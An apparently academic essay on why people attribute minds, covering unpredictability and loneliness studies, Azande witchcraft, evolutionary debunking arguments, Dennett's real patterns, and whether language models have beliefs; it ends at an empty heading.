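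In another experiment that Waytz describes, Barrett and a colleague let some people control an electromagnet that moved marbles. These people rarely described the marbles as having intentions, and did so significantly less often than people who didn't control the magnet. This fits the proposal well, because the people controlling the magnet already knew why the marbles moved and didn't need another explanation.

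### Have the results held up?

The scanner experiment largely repeated the gadget-description experiment, and people again attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets. Other tests have changed the design more and produced mixed results. Waytz reports a study by Eyssel and colleagues in which people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than those who expected a predictable one.

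Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, found no such effect. In their experiment, 54 people moved their heads in step with a robot in one session and out of step with it in another. If unpredictability leads people to attribute minds, the participants should have attributed more of a mind to the robot when it was out of step. But their questionnaire answers and the amount of money they chose to give the robot didn't differ between the sessions. This may not have been a strong test, because the participants had little reason to work out why the robot moved its head.

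In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) directly replicated the finding that lonelier people are more likely to attribute traits such as free will to things like an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. Their study of 178 people also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. Someone who treats an alarm clock as company needn't be trying to explain anything, so the wish for explanations can't be the only reason people attribute minds. Willard and Russell-Wilks accept this, but think that loneliness matters less for belief in gods.

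Their claim that attributing minds takes effort is more doubtful. If it did, people should do it less when distracted, but *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot* (Spatola and Chaminade, 2022) found that people anthropomorphised a robot more when they had less attention to spare. Waytz also reports that adults under mental load were more willing to say that natural things exist for a purpose. This is weaker evidence, since a purpose need not involve a mind, as with the sharp knife.

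One could reply that people can suppose a storm is angry in a moment but need much longer to work out what angers it and how to please it. In any case, the proposal doesn't need the claim about effort, because people could attribute a mind quickly and still do so because they want an explanation.

### Mysterious storms and illnesses

Cross-cultural evidence broadly fits the proposal. In a 2023 study cited by Willard and Russell-Wilks, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found that supernatural explanations across 114 societies were more common for natural phenomena than for social ones. Most people have some idea why their neighbours quarrel or steal, but before modern science they knew little about what causes hail.

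Another possible explanation for the finding is that a theft already has a thief. People who can explain an event by pointing to an ordinary person don't need to add an invisible one, even if they know nothing about what made the thief steal. This explanation would also support the idea that people stop explaining once they reach an agent, but it has less to do with missing mechanisms. In addition, a supernatural explanation doesn't have to mention a mind.

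De Barra and colleagues studied 3,655 Irish folk cures from about a century ago and found that mysterious illnesses had supernatural and ritual cures. Because they compared illnesses within one culture, differences between societies can't explain this pattern. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski had similarly noticed that Melanesian fishermen performed more rituals before deep-sea fishing, where success was uncertain, than before other kinds of fishing. Both findings link ritual to uncertainty, but people can perform a ritual without thinking that anyone is watching.

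### Why the granary fell on these people

In 1937, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard published a book about witchcraft beliefs among the Azande of central Africa. In his best-known example, a granary collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports, but they also wanted to know why the granary had fallen just when these people were underneath, and their answer was witchcraft.

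Termites weakened the granary's posts until they gave way, and the heat of the day sent people there to look for shade. Either causal chain can be traced back indefinitely without reaching anything that made the two meet. Someone who doesn't believe in witches would call their meeting a coincidence, but a witch who wanted to hurt those people would explain why the chains met.

The witch is a causal stopping point for the injuries, because people trace them back to him and no further, but not for the collapse, which the termites explain. Asking about his motive doesn't change this, just as it didn't for the man who poured petrol on the forest fire.

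People do look for the cause of a witch's intention when they want to prevent harm. Willard and Russell-Wilks describe research in which people hid their good fortune because they believed that envy causes witchcraft. They treated envy as an effect of something they could control.

Evans-Pritchard also reported that the Azande did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying or adultery. When someone had chosen to do wrong, the Azande traced the cause no further than that person. They blamed witches for accidents, which had no obvious human decision behind them. This resembles the preference for voluntary acts in the experiments on causal chains.

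The witch's intention may feel like a final answer partly because it would explain why these people in particular were hurt. A wish to hurt them singles them out, whereas the termites would have eaten the posts whoever was sitting below.

An intention also makes the timing unsurprising. Suppose people sit under the granary for two hours a day and, without a witch, it is equally likely to fall at any time. The chance that it falls on them is then 1/12. If a witch would be certain to bring it down while they are there, the accident is 12 times as likely with a witch as without one. Someone who thought the probability of such a witch was 0.2 should raise it to 0.75. Someone who started at 0.001 should raise it only to about 0.012, and can reasonably still call the accident a coincidence.

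On the same assumptions, if 1,200 granaries collapsed in a world without witches, about 100 would fall on somebody. Nobody would ask "Why these people?" about the other 1,100, so they would be easy to overlook as evidence against witchcraft.

If people attribute the intention only after the accident, it cannot help them predict when a granary will fall, just as the beliefs Dennett imagined for a lectern add nothing to our ability to predict what it will do. Blaming a witch rather than coincidence may still comfort people or give them something to do, such as confronting the suspect. Attributing intentions to a chess computer is useful in a different way, because it helps someone predict the computer's next move.

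### Explanations without a mind

A believer in karma can explain why one person falls ill and another doesn't by what each did in an earlier life, without supposing a god decided it. Willard and Russell-Wilks accept that karma can explain the same things as a god. The wish for an explanation therefore can't be enough to produce belief in gods. Their proposal also depends on people turning to minds because minds are familiar. Guthrie doubted that people know themselves well enough for this, but an explanation might only have to *feel* familiar to satisfy someone.

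Karma is also not an entirely clear counterexample, because it explains events without a god but still traces them to something somebody did, often on purpose. Fate is a clearer one. Saying that a man fell ill simply because it was his fate explains the illness without anybody's intention, and some people find that explanation satisfying.

The gadget experiments don't show whether people prefer minds to other explanations. Participants rated how much mind each gadget had, but they didn't choose between a mind and, say, a loose wire. A better test would ask people to choose between both explanations for the same fault, while varying how much the fault matters and how much they know about wiring.

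### When mechanical explanations spread

The proposal's prediction about science has some historical support. Many people now explain disease by germs and the weather by physical processes. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite research on rainmaking rituals in China, which people abandoned without having shown that they didn't work. The rituals no longer seemed plausible once people had learned a different account of what causes rain. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, expect a similar change with robots. People may attribute rich mental lives to robots while robots are new, and less as they come to understand how robots work.

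But the Azande knew about the termites and still blamed a witch. Willard and Russell-Wilks explain such cases by distinguishing the questions people ask. Germ theory explains how a disease spreads, but patients often still wonder "Why me?" and "Why now?" A mechanical explanation should therefore replace a mental one only where both answer the same question.

This qualification is reasonable, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute. If belief in spirits declined, one could say science had answered the question, and if it survived, one could say people were asking a different question. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance which questions a mechanism answers.

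Epidemiology could provide such a test, because it can sometimes explain why one person fell ill and another didn't. A patient might learn that he caught cholera because he drank from a particular well and his neighbour did not. If the proposal is right, learning this should make him less likely to blame a witch. Learning how lightning works should make much less difference to someone who wants to know why it struck her brother, because who gets struck is largely a matter of chance.

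## Whether a useful origin makes the attribution suspect

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. For example, someone who learns why people blame witches may stop believing in witches, even if nobody has shown that witches don't exist. If people attribute minds to their neighbours for equally practical reasons, the belief that their neighbours have minds may be open to the same doubt.

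Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gave such arguments a general form, with a causal premise about what process explains the belief and an epistemic premise that this process is "off-track". Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, define an off-track process as one that produces beliefs whether or not they are true. The argument applies to minds as follows.

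1. People attribute minds because doing so paid.
2. It would have paid whether or not minds existed.
3. Beliefs formed that way are unjustified.
4. So the belief that there are minds is unjustified.

The conclusion leaves open whether minds exist. Suppose a traveller believes her train leaves at nine, then realises she got the time from a novel. She has lost her reason for the belief, but the train may still leave at nine.

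The first premise is plausible as an account of why people can attribute minds. Whether they first did so to anticipate rivals, choose partners or end explanations, it probably brought some benefit. The premise is less plausible as an account of why they hold particular beliefs about minds. Ruth's friend believes that Ruth intends to visit her brother because Ruth said so, and evolution explains only why the friend can understand such a remark. Defenders of religion also distinguish general from specific beliefs, though Lim, in *Cognitive Science of Religion and Folk Theistic Belief*, criticises replies that depend on this distinction.

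### What would make the attribution pay?

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. We can test that premise by asking what would make an attribution useful if nothing in the world corresponded to it.

A woman hears her neighbour slamming doors, concludes that her music has made him angry, and apologises, and he calms down. Her attribution of anger is useful because it matches something about him. If nothing in him linked the music, the slamming and the apology, guesses like hers about how to calm him would succeed no more often than chance.

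The villagers' offerings to an angry storm, by contrast, only seem to work. The weather would be the same without them, whereas the neighbour would stay angry for longer without an apology. Believing in the spirit might still comfort the villagers or bring them together, but it could do so even if nobody controls the weather. The second premise is therefore true of the storm but false of the neighbour.

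Wilkins and Griffiths call a link between true belief and success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of 312 AD that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. They argue that commonsense beliefs have such a link, because acting on a commonsense belief tends to succeed if it is true and fail if it is false. Following the philosopher G. E. Moore, they include the beliefs that other people exist and that they know many of the same things we do.

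Wilkins and Griffiths argue that forming true beliefs is one way of increasing fitness. The common objection that natural selection favours fitness and is indifferent to truth therefore, they reply, treats a means as a rival to its end. Some frogs, for example, signal by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured waving because it is quiet or because it works beside noisy streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured it for working beside streams or for increasing fitness, because working beside streams is how it increases fitness.

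Even a useful error may depend on something real. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which an animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives more often as a result. The animal misjudges the distance, but the mistake would not help it if there were no predators.

An apology to the neighbour works if he has some state that loud music causes and an apology removes, whether or not he feels anything. Its success therefore supports attributing that state to him, but not a feeling. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, distinguishes between inferring someone's mental state from their behaviour and inferring it because one is usually in that state oneself when behaving the same way. Successful prediction supports the first inference but does little for the second when the state is a feeling,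 so debunking arguments about experience need a separate answer.

### Sensitivity, safety and the genetic fallacy

Philosophers have made "connection with truth" more precise in two ways. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. It is safe if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Sensitivity and safety are usually proposed as conditions for knowledge, but learning that a belief lacks one of them may also be a reason to give it up.

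The woman's belief that her neighbour is angry is sensitive, because if he were calm, he would not be slamming doors. Assuming that storms have only physical causes, the villagers' belief in an angry spirit is not sensitive, because they would have held it whether or not there was one.

Sensitivity can be too demanding. The woman also believes that her neighbour is not an unfeeling duplicate who behaves exactly as a person would. If he were one, she would still believe that he wasn't, so this belief is insensitive. But it is safe if such duplicates are only hypothetical, since she could not easily have met one.

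The result of either test depends on what exists. If a spirit caused every storm, then without the spirit there might have been no storms and no belief in it, so the belief would be sensitive. A debunker therefore needs some evidence about whether spirits exist, as well as a theory of why people believe in them.

The third premise may also seem to commit the genetic fallacy, which is to reject a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the structure because of later evidence. Jong and Visala say in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* that debunking arguments seem at first sight to make this mistake by confusing how people arrive at a belief with what justifies it.

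The origin of a belief matters when the believer has no other evidence for it. A traveller who got her train time from a novel should doubt it until she looks at the station's departure board. People check their beliefs about one another's minds in a similar way whenever they predict what somebody will do and turn out to be right. Suppose villagers make offerings to calm storms because they believe a storm has a mind. They may think they have checked this belief too, but they have never compared what storms do after an offering with what storms do without one.

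### One detector in two settings

The third premise also assumes that a way of forming beliefs is either good everywhere or bad everywhere. Suppose someone detects 99 per cent of the agents she encounters but also mistakes 20 per cent of other things for agents. The table shows the results when she judges 1,000 candidates in each of two places.

| Setting | Agents among 1,000 candidates | Agents detected | False alarms | Share of "agent" verdicts that are right |
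|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street, where nine in ten are agents | 900 | 891 | 20 | 98% |
| Empty wood, where one in 200 is | 5 | about 5 | 199 | 2% |

She uses the same eyes and the same rule in both places. When she judges that someone is there, she can trust that judgment in the street but should nearly always reject it in the wood. The philosopher Michael Murray makes a similar point by comparing a whistled tune heard in the hall with creaks heard in an abandoned house.

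Showing that people are usually wrong when they attribute minds to storms does not show that they are usually wrong about their neighbours' minds. Nor is people's success in understanding one another evidence that a storm spirit exists.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman raises a more general challenge. He argues that evolution has shaped even ordinary perception to be useful instead of true. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer's desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in different parts of the disk, and the desktop is useful because it hides this. If people's perceptions of tables and trees are like folders, their perceptions of agents probably are too.

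Prakash, Stephens and colleagues make the mathematical case in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. In their example, an animal chooses between two sensations, called red and green here, that three foods can produce. Food A is the most nutritious but the rarest. The table shows how likely each food is given each sensation.

| Food | Benefit | Probability if red | Probability if green |
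|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |
| Average benefit | | 5 | 6.6 |

An animal with the "Truth" strategy assumes that each sensation came from the food most likely to have caused it. It takes red for B and green for C, chooses red because it prefers B, and gets an average benefit of 5. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy compares the average benefits of red and green, chooses green, and gets 6.6. In a large population, Fitness-only animals would drive out Truth animals.

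Prakash and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. Across all possible benefits and starting probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensations the animal can have. This minimum is one third for four sensations and 0.98 for 101. They treat the two strategies' first choices as unrelated, but both choices depend on the same benefits and probabilities, so they should often agree.

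A more serious problem is the definition of "Truth". The losing animal ignores a one-in-five chance of an excellent meal because something else is more likely, while the winner considers every probability in the table. An animal that believed those probabilities and wanted the best meal would also choose green, just as a listener who correctly thinks a predator unlikely may still run. The example shows that an animal can do worse by acting only on the most likely possibility. It doesn't show that accurate beliefs are a disadvantage.

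Prakash and colleagues could answer that an animal might evolve a liking for green without representing any probabilities. That is possible, but such an animal needn't have any belief about the food, true or false. The liking would also help the animal only while green foods were more nutritious on average.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that the result depends on giving the animal only one task. They imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. If the frog only had to lay eggs, it could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same, because both are bad for eggs. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog needs to tell these pools apart.

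They tested this by simulating the evolution of agents that saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as one of two colours. They called an agent's perception veridical if each colour covered an unbroken range of amounts. Agents knew which task they faced but could not change how they saw the resource to suit it. With one task, the most common strategy at the end was non-veridical in 92 per cent of 1,000 simulations. With 200 tasks it was veridical in most simulations, and with 2,000 it was veridical in 97 per cent.

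The last result falls far short of showing that animals see the world as it is, since an agent that sees only "more" and "less" counts as veridical. Dalla Riva proves a more precise version in *Between Interface and Truth*. When one way of perceiving has to serve many tasks, selection preserves the distinctions those tasks need, as far as the animal's capacity allows, and other distinctions can disappear without any loss. In this framework, fitness can beat truth when perception serves a single task.

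Which distinctions a model keeps matters more than how many it keeps. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examined every way of grouping four equally likely states of a miniature world. One grouping keeps one bit of information and allows perfect performance on a task, while another keeps 1.5 bits but allows only 75 per cent accuracy, because it merges two states that require different answers. Adding distinctions to a grouping never lowered the best accuracy it allowed. In 135 such comparisons, the finer grouping did better in 90 and equally well in 45. Having less information was no advantage unless information carried a penalty.

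People deal with the same neighbour as a rival, a customer, a friend and a source of news, and they use much the same ideas about what he wants and thinks each time. By Berke and colleagues' reasoning, those ideas should preserve real differences, such as whether he is angry or calm, misinformed or well informed. People could track these differences without knowing what anger or belief is, just as a frog can tell salty water from fresh without knowing what salt is.

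False beliefs can also be useful by changing how people treat one another. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) models agents that misperceive the payoffs of their actions and can end up cooperating more than they rationally should. An individual who suddenly saw the payoffs correctly could do better for a while by exploiting her neighbours. In this model, the mistake brings a benefit without saving any effort, as belief in a watchful god might.

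Critics have also called Hoffman's argument self-defeating because it relies on evolutionary theory, which people developed by observing organisms. In *There will never be a theory of everything*, Hoffman replies that scientific theories are provisional models which deeper theories will replace. But if evolutionary theory is provisional, any conclusion he draws from it about perception is provisional too.

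### Do explanations of religion debunk it?

Wilkins and Griffiths find no Milvian bridge for religious beliefs. In one of the evolutionary accounts they discuss, believers show loyalty to their community by believing in a god, at some sacrifice to themselves, and the community offers support and protection in return. On this account, Constantine's Christian battle standard helped him win because it sent a signal to his mostly Christian troops, which it would have done whether or not Christianity was true.

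Other debunkers rely on the hyperactive agency detection device. The philosopher Robert Nola argues that people shouldn't trust it when it suggests a god, because it produces more false alarms than real detections. This is a weak basis for the argument, because the experiments on false detection gave little support to the idea that people generally over-detect agents. The argument also leaves out how often a god is present. As the table about the street and the wood shows, one would need to know this to calculate how often people are wrong when they sense a god.

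Barrett leaves open whether the gods people sense are real. A theist can suggest that God gave people this capacity so that they would notice him. The psychology neither supports this suggestion nor rules it out.

Wilkins and Griffiths' version doesn't need a hyperactive device, but it has a different difficulty. Scientists do not include gods among the causes in evolutionary explanations, so it is no surprise that they explain religion without saying whether a god exists. The debunker can reply that the explanations work without a god. Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?* attributes this reasoning to Dennett: if everyday mental capacities can explain religious belief, nobody needs to suppose that gods exist to explain it. Widespread belief in gods would then be little evidence that they exist. The same reasoning fails for the angry neighbour, because nobody can explain why apologies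 work without mentioning something about him.

Matthew Braddock bases another argument on the fact that monotheists think most of the gods people have worshipped do not exist. If the same mental mechanisms led to belief in all these gods and in the monotheist's own, then she must accept that those mechanisms have usually produced false beliefs. She can reply that she has other grounds for her belief. Wilkins and Griffiths agree that an evolutionary explanation of a religious belief does not weaken any independent reasons for it.

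## Whether beliefs, goals and agents are real

An apology calms an angry neighbour because something about him matches the idea that he is angry. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a state of his brain, a pattern in what he does and would do, or a process so unlike anger as we ordinarily describe it that a mature science would have no use for the word. They disagree about beliefs and goals in the same way. Nearly all of them accept that attributing beliefs and goals predicts behaviour well, but they disagree about why.

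### Why might the predictions succeed?

Jerry Fodor held that explanations in terms of beliefs succeed because beliefs are brain structures that work like sentences in an inner code, which he called the language of thought. His best-known argument is that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, as one would expect if the brain builds thoughts from parts it can rearrange. Dennett describes this position as the view that the process in the brain follows the pattern of belief exactly, and that slips and distractions add the noise observers see in behavior.

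If Fodor is right, brain research could show that people have no beliefs. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains why this worried Dennett. The people who believe snow is white might turn out to share no type of brain state and no program. A theory that identifies the belief with one such state or program would then imply that nobody believes snow is white.

Dennett's early answer was instrumentalism. He treated beliefs as tools for prediction and called them "idealized fictions". In his example, engineers build two robots to act like a woman called Mary. One has inner processes closely modelled on hers, and the other runs a quite different program. We can predict the actions of both robots equally well by attributing Mary's beliefs to them, so in Dennett's view the attribution implies nothing about the program. If he is right, discoveries about the brain can't discredit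 attributing beliefs to people. But there ought to be a reason why a fiction keeps giving the right predictions, and instrumentalism doesn't provide one.

Paul Churchland denies that beliefs exist, a position called eliminativism. In 1981 he argued that everyday psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with the rest of science. He therefore expected neuroscience to replace it, except perhaps in daily life. On this view, its successful predictions show only that a false theory can work within limits, as the idea that the Sun climbs the sky does. Dennett replies that a full description of someone's neurons would explain some of the behaviour that everyday psychology predicts wrongly, but using it would take far too much work. That difficulty is a good reason to go on talking about beliefs, but it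 doesn't show that they exist.

In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), Adam Toon defends mental fictionalism, the view that people talk about the mind as if it were an inner world containing things like the sentences and pictures they know from public life. A metaphor can convey facts without being literally true. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot conveys where it is, because Italy's coastline is shaped like a boot. Similarly, "she believes a child is in the road" can convey how a driver is ready to act even if nothing in her head resembles a sentence. Fictionalists therefore see no reason to give up such talk, and they can explain its success by facts about behaviour.

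Bennett separates the question of whether statements such as "she believes that a child is in the road" are true from the question of whether there are items called beliefs, as the noun may misleadingly suggest. Someone could agree with Toon that there are no such items and still hold that the driver really does believe a child is in the road.

### Bars in the noise

Dennett's later answer is that behaviour contains a real pattern. He introduces the idea with a much simpler example, a computer program that prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Dennett printed six frames, with noise levels from 1 to 50 per cent.

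One way to send a frame to somebody is to report every dot in order, which takes 900 bits. Another is to send the instruction for making the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett gives no figures for the saving, but information theory supplies them. If each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour, recording the exceptions takes on average at least

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

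At 1 per cent noise the minimum is 900 × 0.0808, or about 73 bits. The table compares the minimum with the obvious method of numbering the dots and listing the wrong ones, which takes 10 bits for each wrong dot. The instruction for the bars adds a few bits to either method.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Fewest bits needed for the exceptions | Bits needed to list them by number |
|---|---|---|---|
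| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 2,970 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

At 10 per cent noise, the obvious method saves no bits. A better code records the gaps between wrong dots and gives the most common gaps the shortest labels, which takes less than half of the 900 bits. Since a shorter description exists, the bars are real by Dennett's test, even if the person describing them doesn't find it. At 50 per cent noise, no code shortens the description on average. Although the same program made that frame, Dennett thinks it is close to a contradiction to say that the bars are still in it.

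An orderly process can therefore produce results with no pattern, and Dennett shows that a neat pattern can also come from a process with no neat parts. He starts with dots scattered in five blurred clusters. A small window then lands repeatedly at random on the frame, and each time the three dots inside it take the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appear, though nothing in the process specifies them. Dennett and Churchland suggest that beliefs look sharp for a similar reason, because people have to put what is in their heads into separate words. This doesn't refute Fodor, but it means the tidiness of beliefs is weak evidence for tidy sentences in the brain.

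Often an observer needs to know only that a frame has bars with 25 per cent noise, not which dots are wrong. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is then very easy to compress, since one can model a series of coin tosses by tossing a coin. Someone who predicts that a commuter will take his usual route nine days out of ten uses this kind of description.

### A chess player made of squares

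The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is an example closer to minds. It runs on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. At every step, a square stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

Parts of the Game of Life can be predicted more quickly by thinking in terms of patterns than by working through the squares. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears after four steps slightly further along a diagonal. A different pattern, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Someone who knows these patterns can predict a collision between them, though she will be wrong if stray squares get in the way. She is using a real regularity in which squares turn on, even though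 no square ever moves and the glider's motion could be called only apparent.

Mathematicians have proved that such arrangements can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ squares, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each square were a millimetre wide. Predicting the machine's next chess move from the rule alone would mean following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps, but anyone who realised that it was playing chess could just look for a good move.

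Dennett holds that beliefs are patterns that can cause things, though critics have taken him to mean that they cannot. His example is a restaurant's English sign offering a free lunch, which will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign says will affect the crowd much more than changing its colour or lettering, so the best way to predict and control the crowd is to consider what the sign leads people to believe. Dennett argues that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a cause.

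Unlike instrumentalism, the real-pattern view explains why we can predict people's behaviour from their beliefs. Their behaviour really does follow the patterns we describe when we attribute beliefs to them. The view's weakness is that shorter descriptions are easy to find, and not all of them seem to describe something real.

### Which shorter descriptions count?

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross make the test stricter and apply it to everything in science, including physical objects. They say a real pattern must support predictions about new data from some physically possible point of view, and must capture something that would be lost without it. The desire Dennett imagined for a lectern fails the second condition, because we lose nothing by saying only that the lectern stays where it is. Beliefs that meet both conditions are, in their account, as real as anything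 else the sciences describe.

*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* adds a way to compare descriptions by summing the length of each description and the length of the corrections it needs. For example, the digits 0110111001101110 can be described in several ways. "Repeat 01 eight times" has a pattern only two digits long but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" has eight digits and two errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string has no errors but uses 16 digits, for a total of 16. Repeating 01101110 twice does best, with eight digits and no errors, for a total of 8. An interpreter who invents a new belief to explain every odd thing a man does is in effect copying out the string.

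Suñé and Martínez derive their criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another. They argue that their criterion is therefore simpler and clearer than others based on compression.

Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed record of a system's fine-grained behaviour. Tyler Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines this link between simple models and compressed data. One difficulty is that "the driver will brake" is very short, but it hardly shortens a list of where every atom in her body will be. It summarises a few large-scale facts instead, such as whether the car stops, and somebody has to decide that those are the facts to predict.

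According to Geometry Matters, Millhouse also argues that a pattern is likely to be less real if it needs a more complex interpretation. This would rule out a chess game "found" in the vibrations of a rock, because the dictionary for translating vibrations into moves would have to contain the whole game.

### Two accounts of the same woman

Sometimes two descriptions work equally well. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have each worked out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Suppose they each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about what she will do. They agree on 90, and 85 of those shared predictions come true. They disagree on the other ten, and each gets five right, so both make 90 correct predictions. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own account.

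Donald Davidson compared such accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison makes the problem look too easy. Converting one scale to the other never changes a forecast, but Brown and Jones may disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that there may be no further fact about which one gives her true beliefs.

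Fodor would look for that fact in Ella's brain. Dennett accepts that examining her brain closely enough shortly before she acted, and perhaps much earlier, would have favoured Brown's prediction. But that would mean predicting from mechanisms instead of beliefs, and the result could favour Brown this time and Jones the next. The indeterminacy is also limited, because both accounts must succeed over the long run, and in this example they agree nine times out of ten. A third interpreter who says that Ella thinks bullets are chocolates will have to keep inventing further beliefs to explain what she does.

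### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that gives sensible replies throughout a long conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own, since everything clever in its replies came from the programmers.

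Nobody could build Block's machine. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which implies about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible texts of 1,000 letters, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In practice, then, sensible conversation is good evidence of something more than a list. But Block's argument is about what having a mind consists in, so the machine only has to be conceivable.

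The machine is a problem for Dennett because its replies contain the same pattern as a person's. Someone could predict them by attributing beliefs to the machine, and the attribution would summarise a vast number of possible conversations. In his example of the two robots, Dennett attributed Mary's beliefs to a robot whose program was unlike hers, which suggests he would accept that the machine has beliefs too.

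One could instead require that something inside the machine connect the replies. Whatever underlies a woman's belief that the bakery is open affects where she walks, what she tells a friend and whether she takes her purse. Altering it would change all of these together, whereas altering one entry in Block's list would change only one reply. This requirement excludes the list without requiring sentences in the brain, so it is a modest step from Dennett towards Fodor. It seems reasonable, because people consider others' beliefs to work out how to change their behaviour as well as to predict it.

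### Do language models have beliefs?

A language model is far too small to contain Block's list, but whether it has beliefs is disputed for similar reasons. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationists consider patterns in a system's overall behaviour enough for it to have beliefs, because they hold that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that this view attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

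Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the models' behaviour has the right pattern. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social-science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. From some of a model's answers they estimated its supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used that number to predict the other answers.

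For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, just asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full estimate.

Some questions presented the same choice in different terms. Accepting a bet at 2 to 1, acting when the probability exceeds one third, and treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm should all lead to the same decision. Weaker models often needed more confidence to bet than to make the same choice in other terms. The strongest models showed hardly any of this inconsistency, and they remained predictable on kinds of questions and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the predictor.

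These results are good evidence of a real pattern, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact, but they don't settle what has the belief. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities, about half of the variation came from which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. The belief may therefore belong partly to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role, so an observer has to decide whether the beliefs are the model's or the character's.

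Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way an interpretationist defines a belief, but as a stipulation rather than a theory of what belief is. Researchers can therefore study quasi-beliefs without first agreeing on whether they are real beliefs. By contrast, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if one accepts Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents.

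*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. These agents are programs that store plans and observations as sentences and use a language model to act on them. They may even fit Fodor's theory more obviously than people do, because anyone can open their memory and read the sentences. Someone who thinks that beliefs require a mechanism like the human one could still deny that language agents have beliefs.

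### Does every mind need an interpreter?

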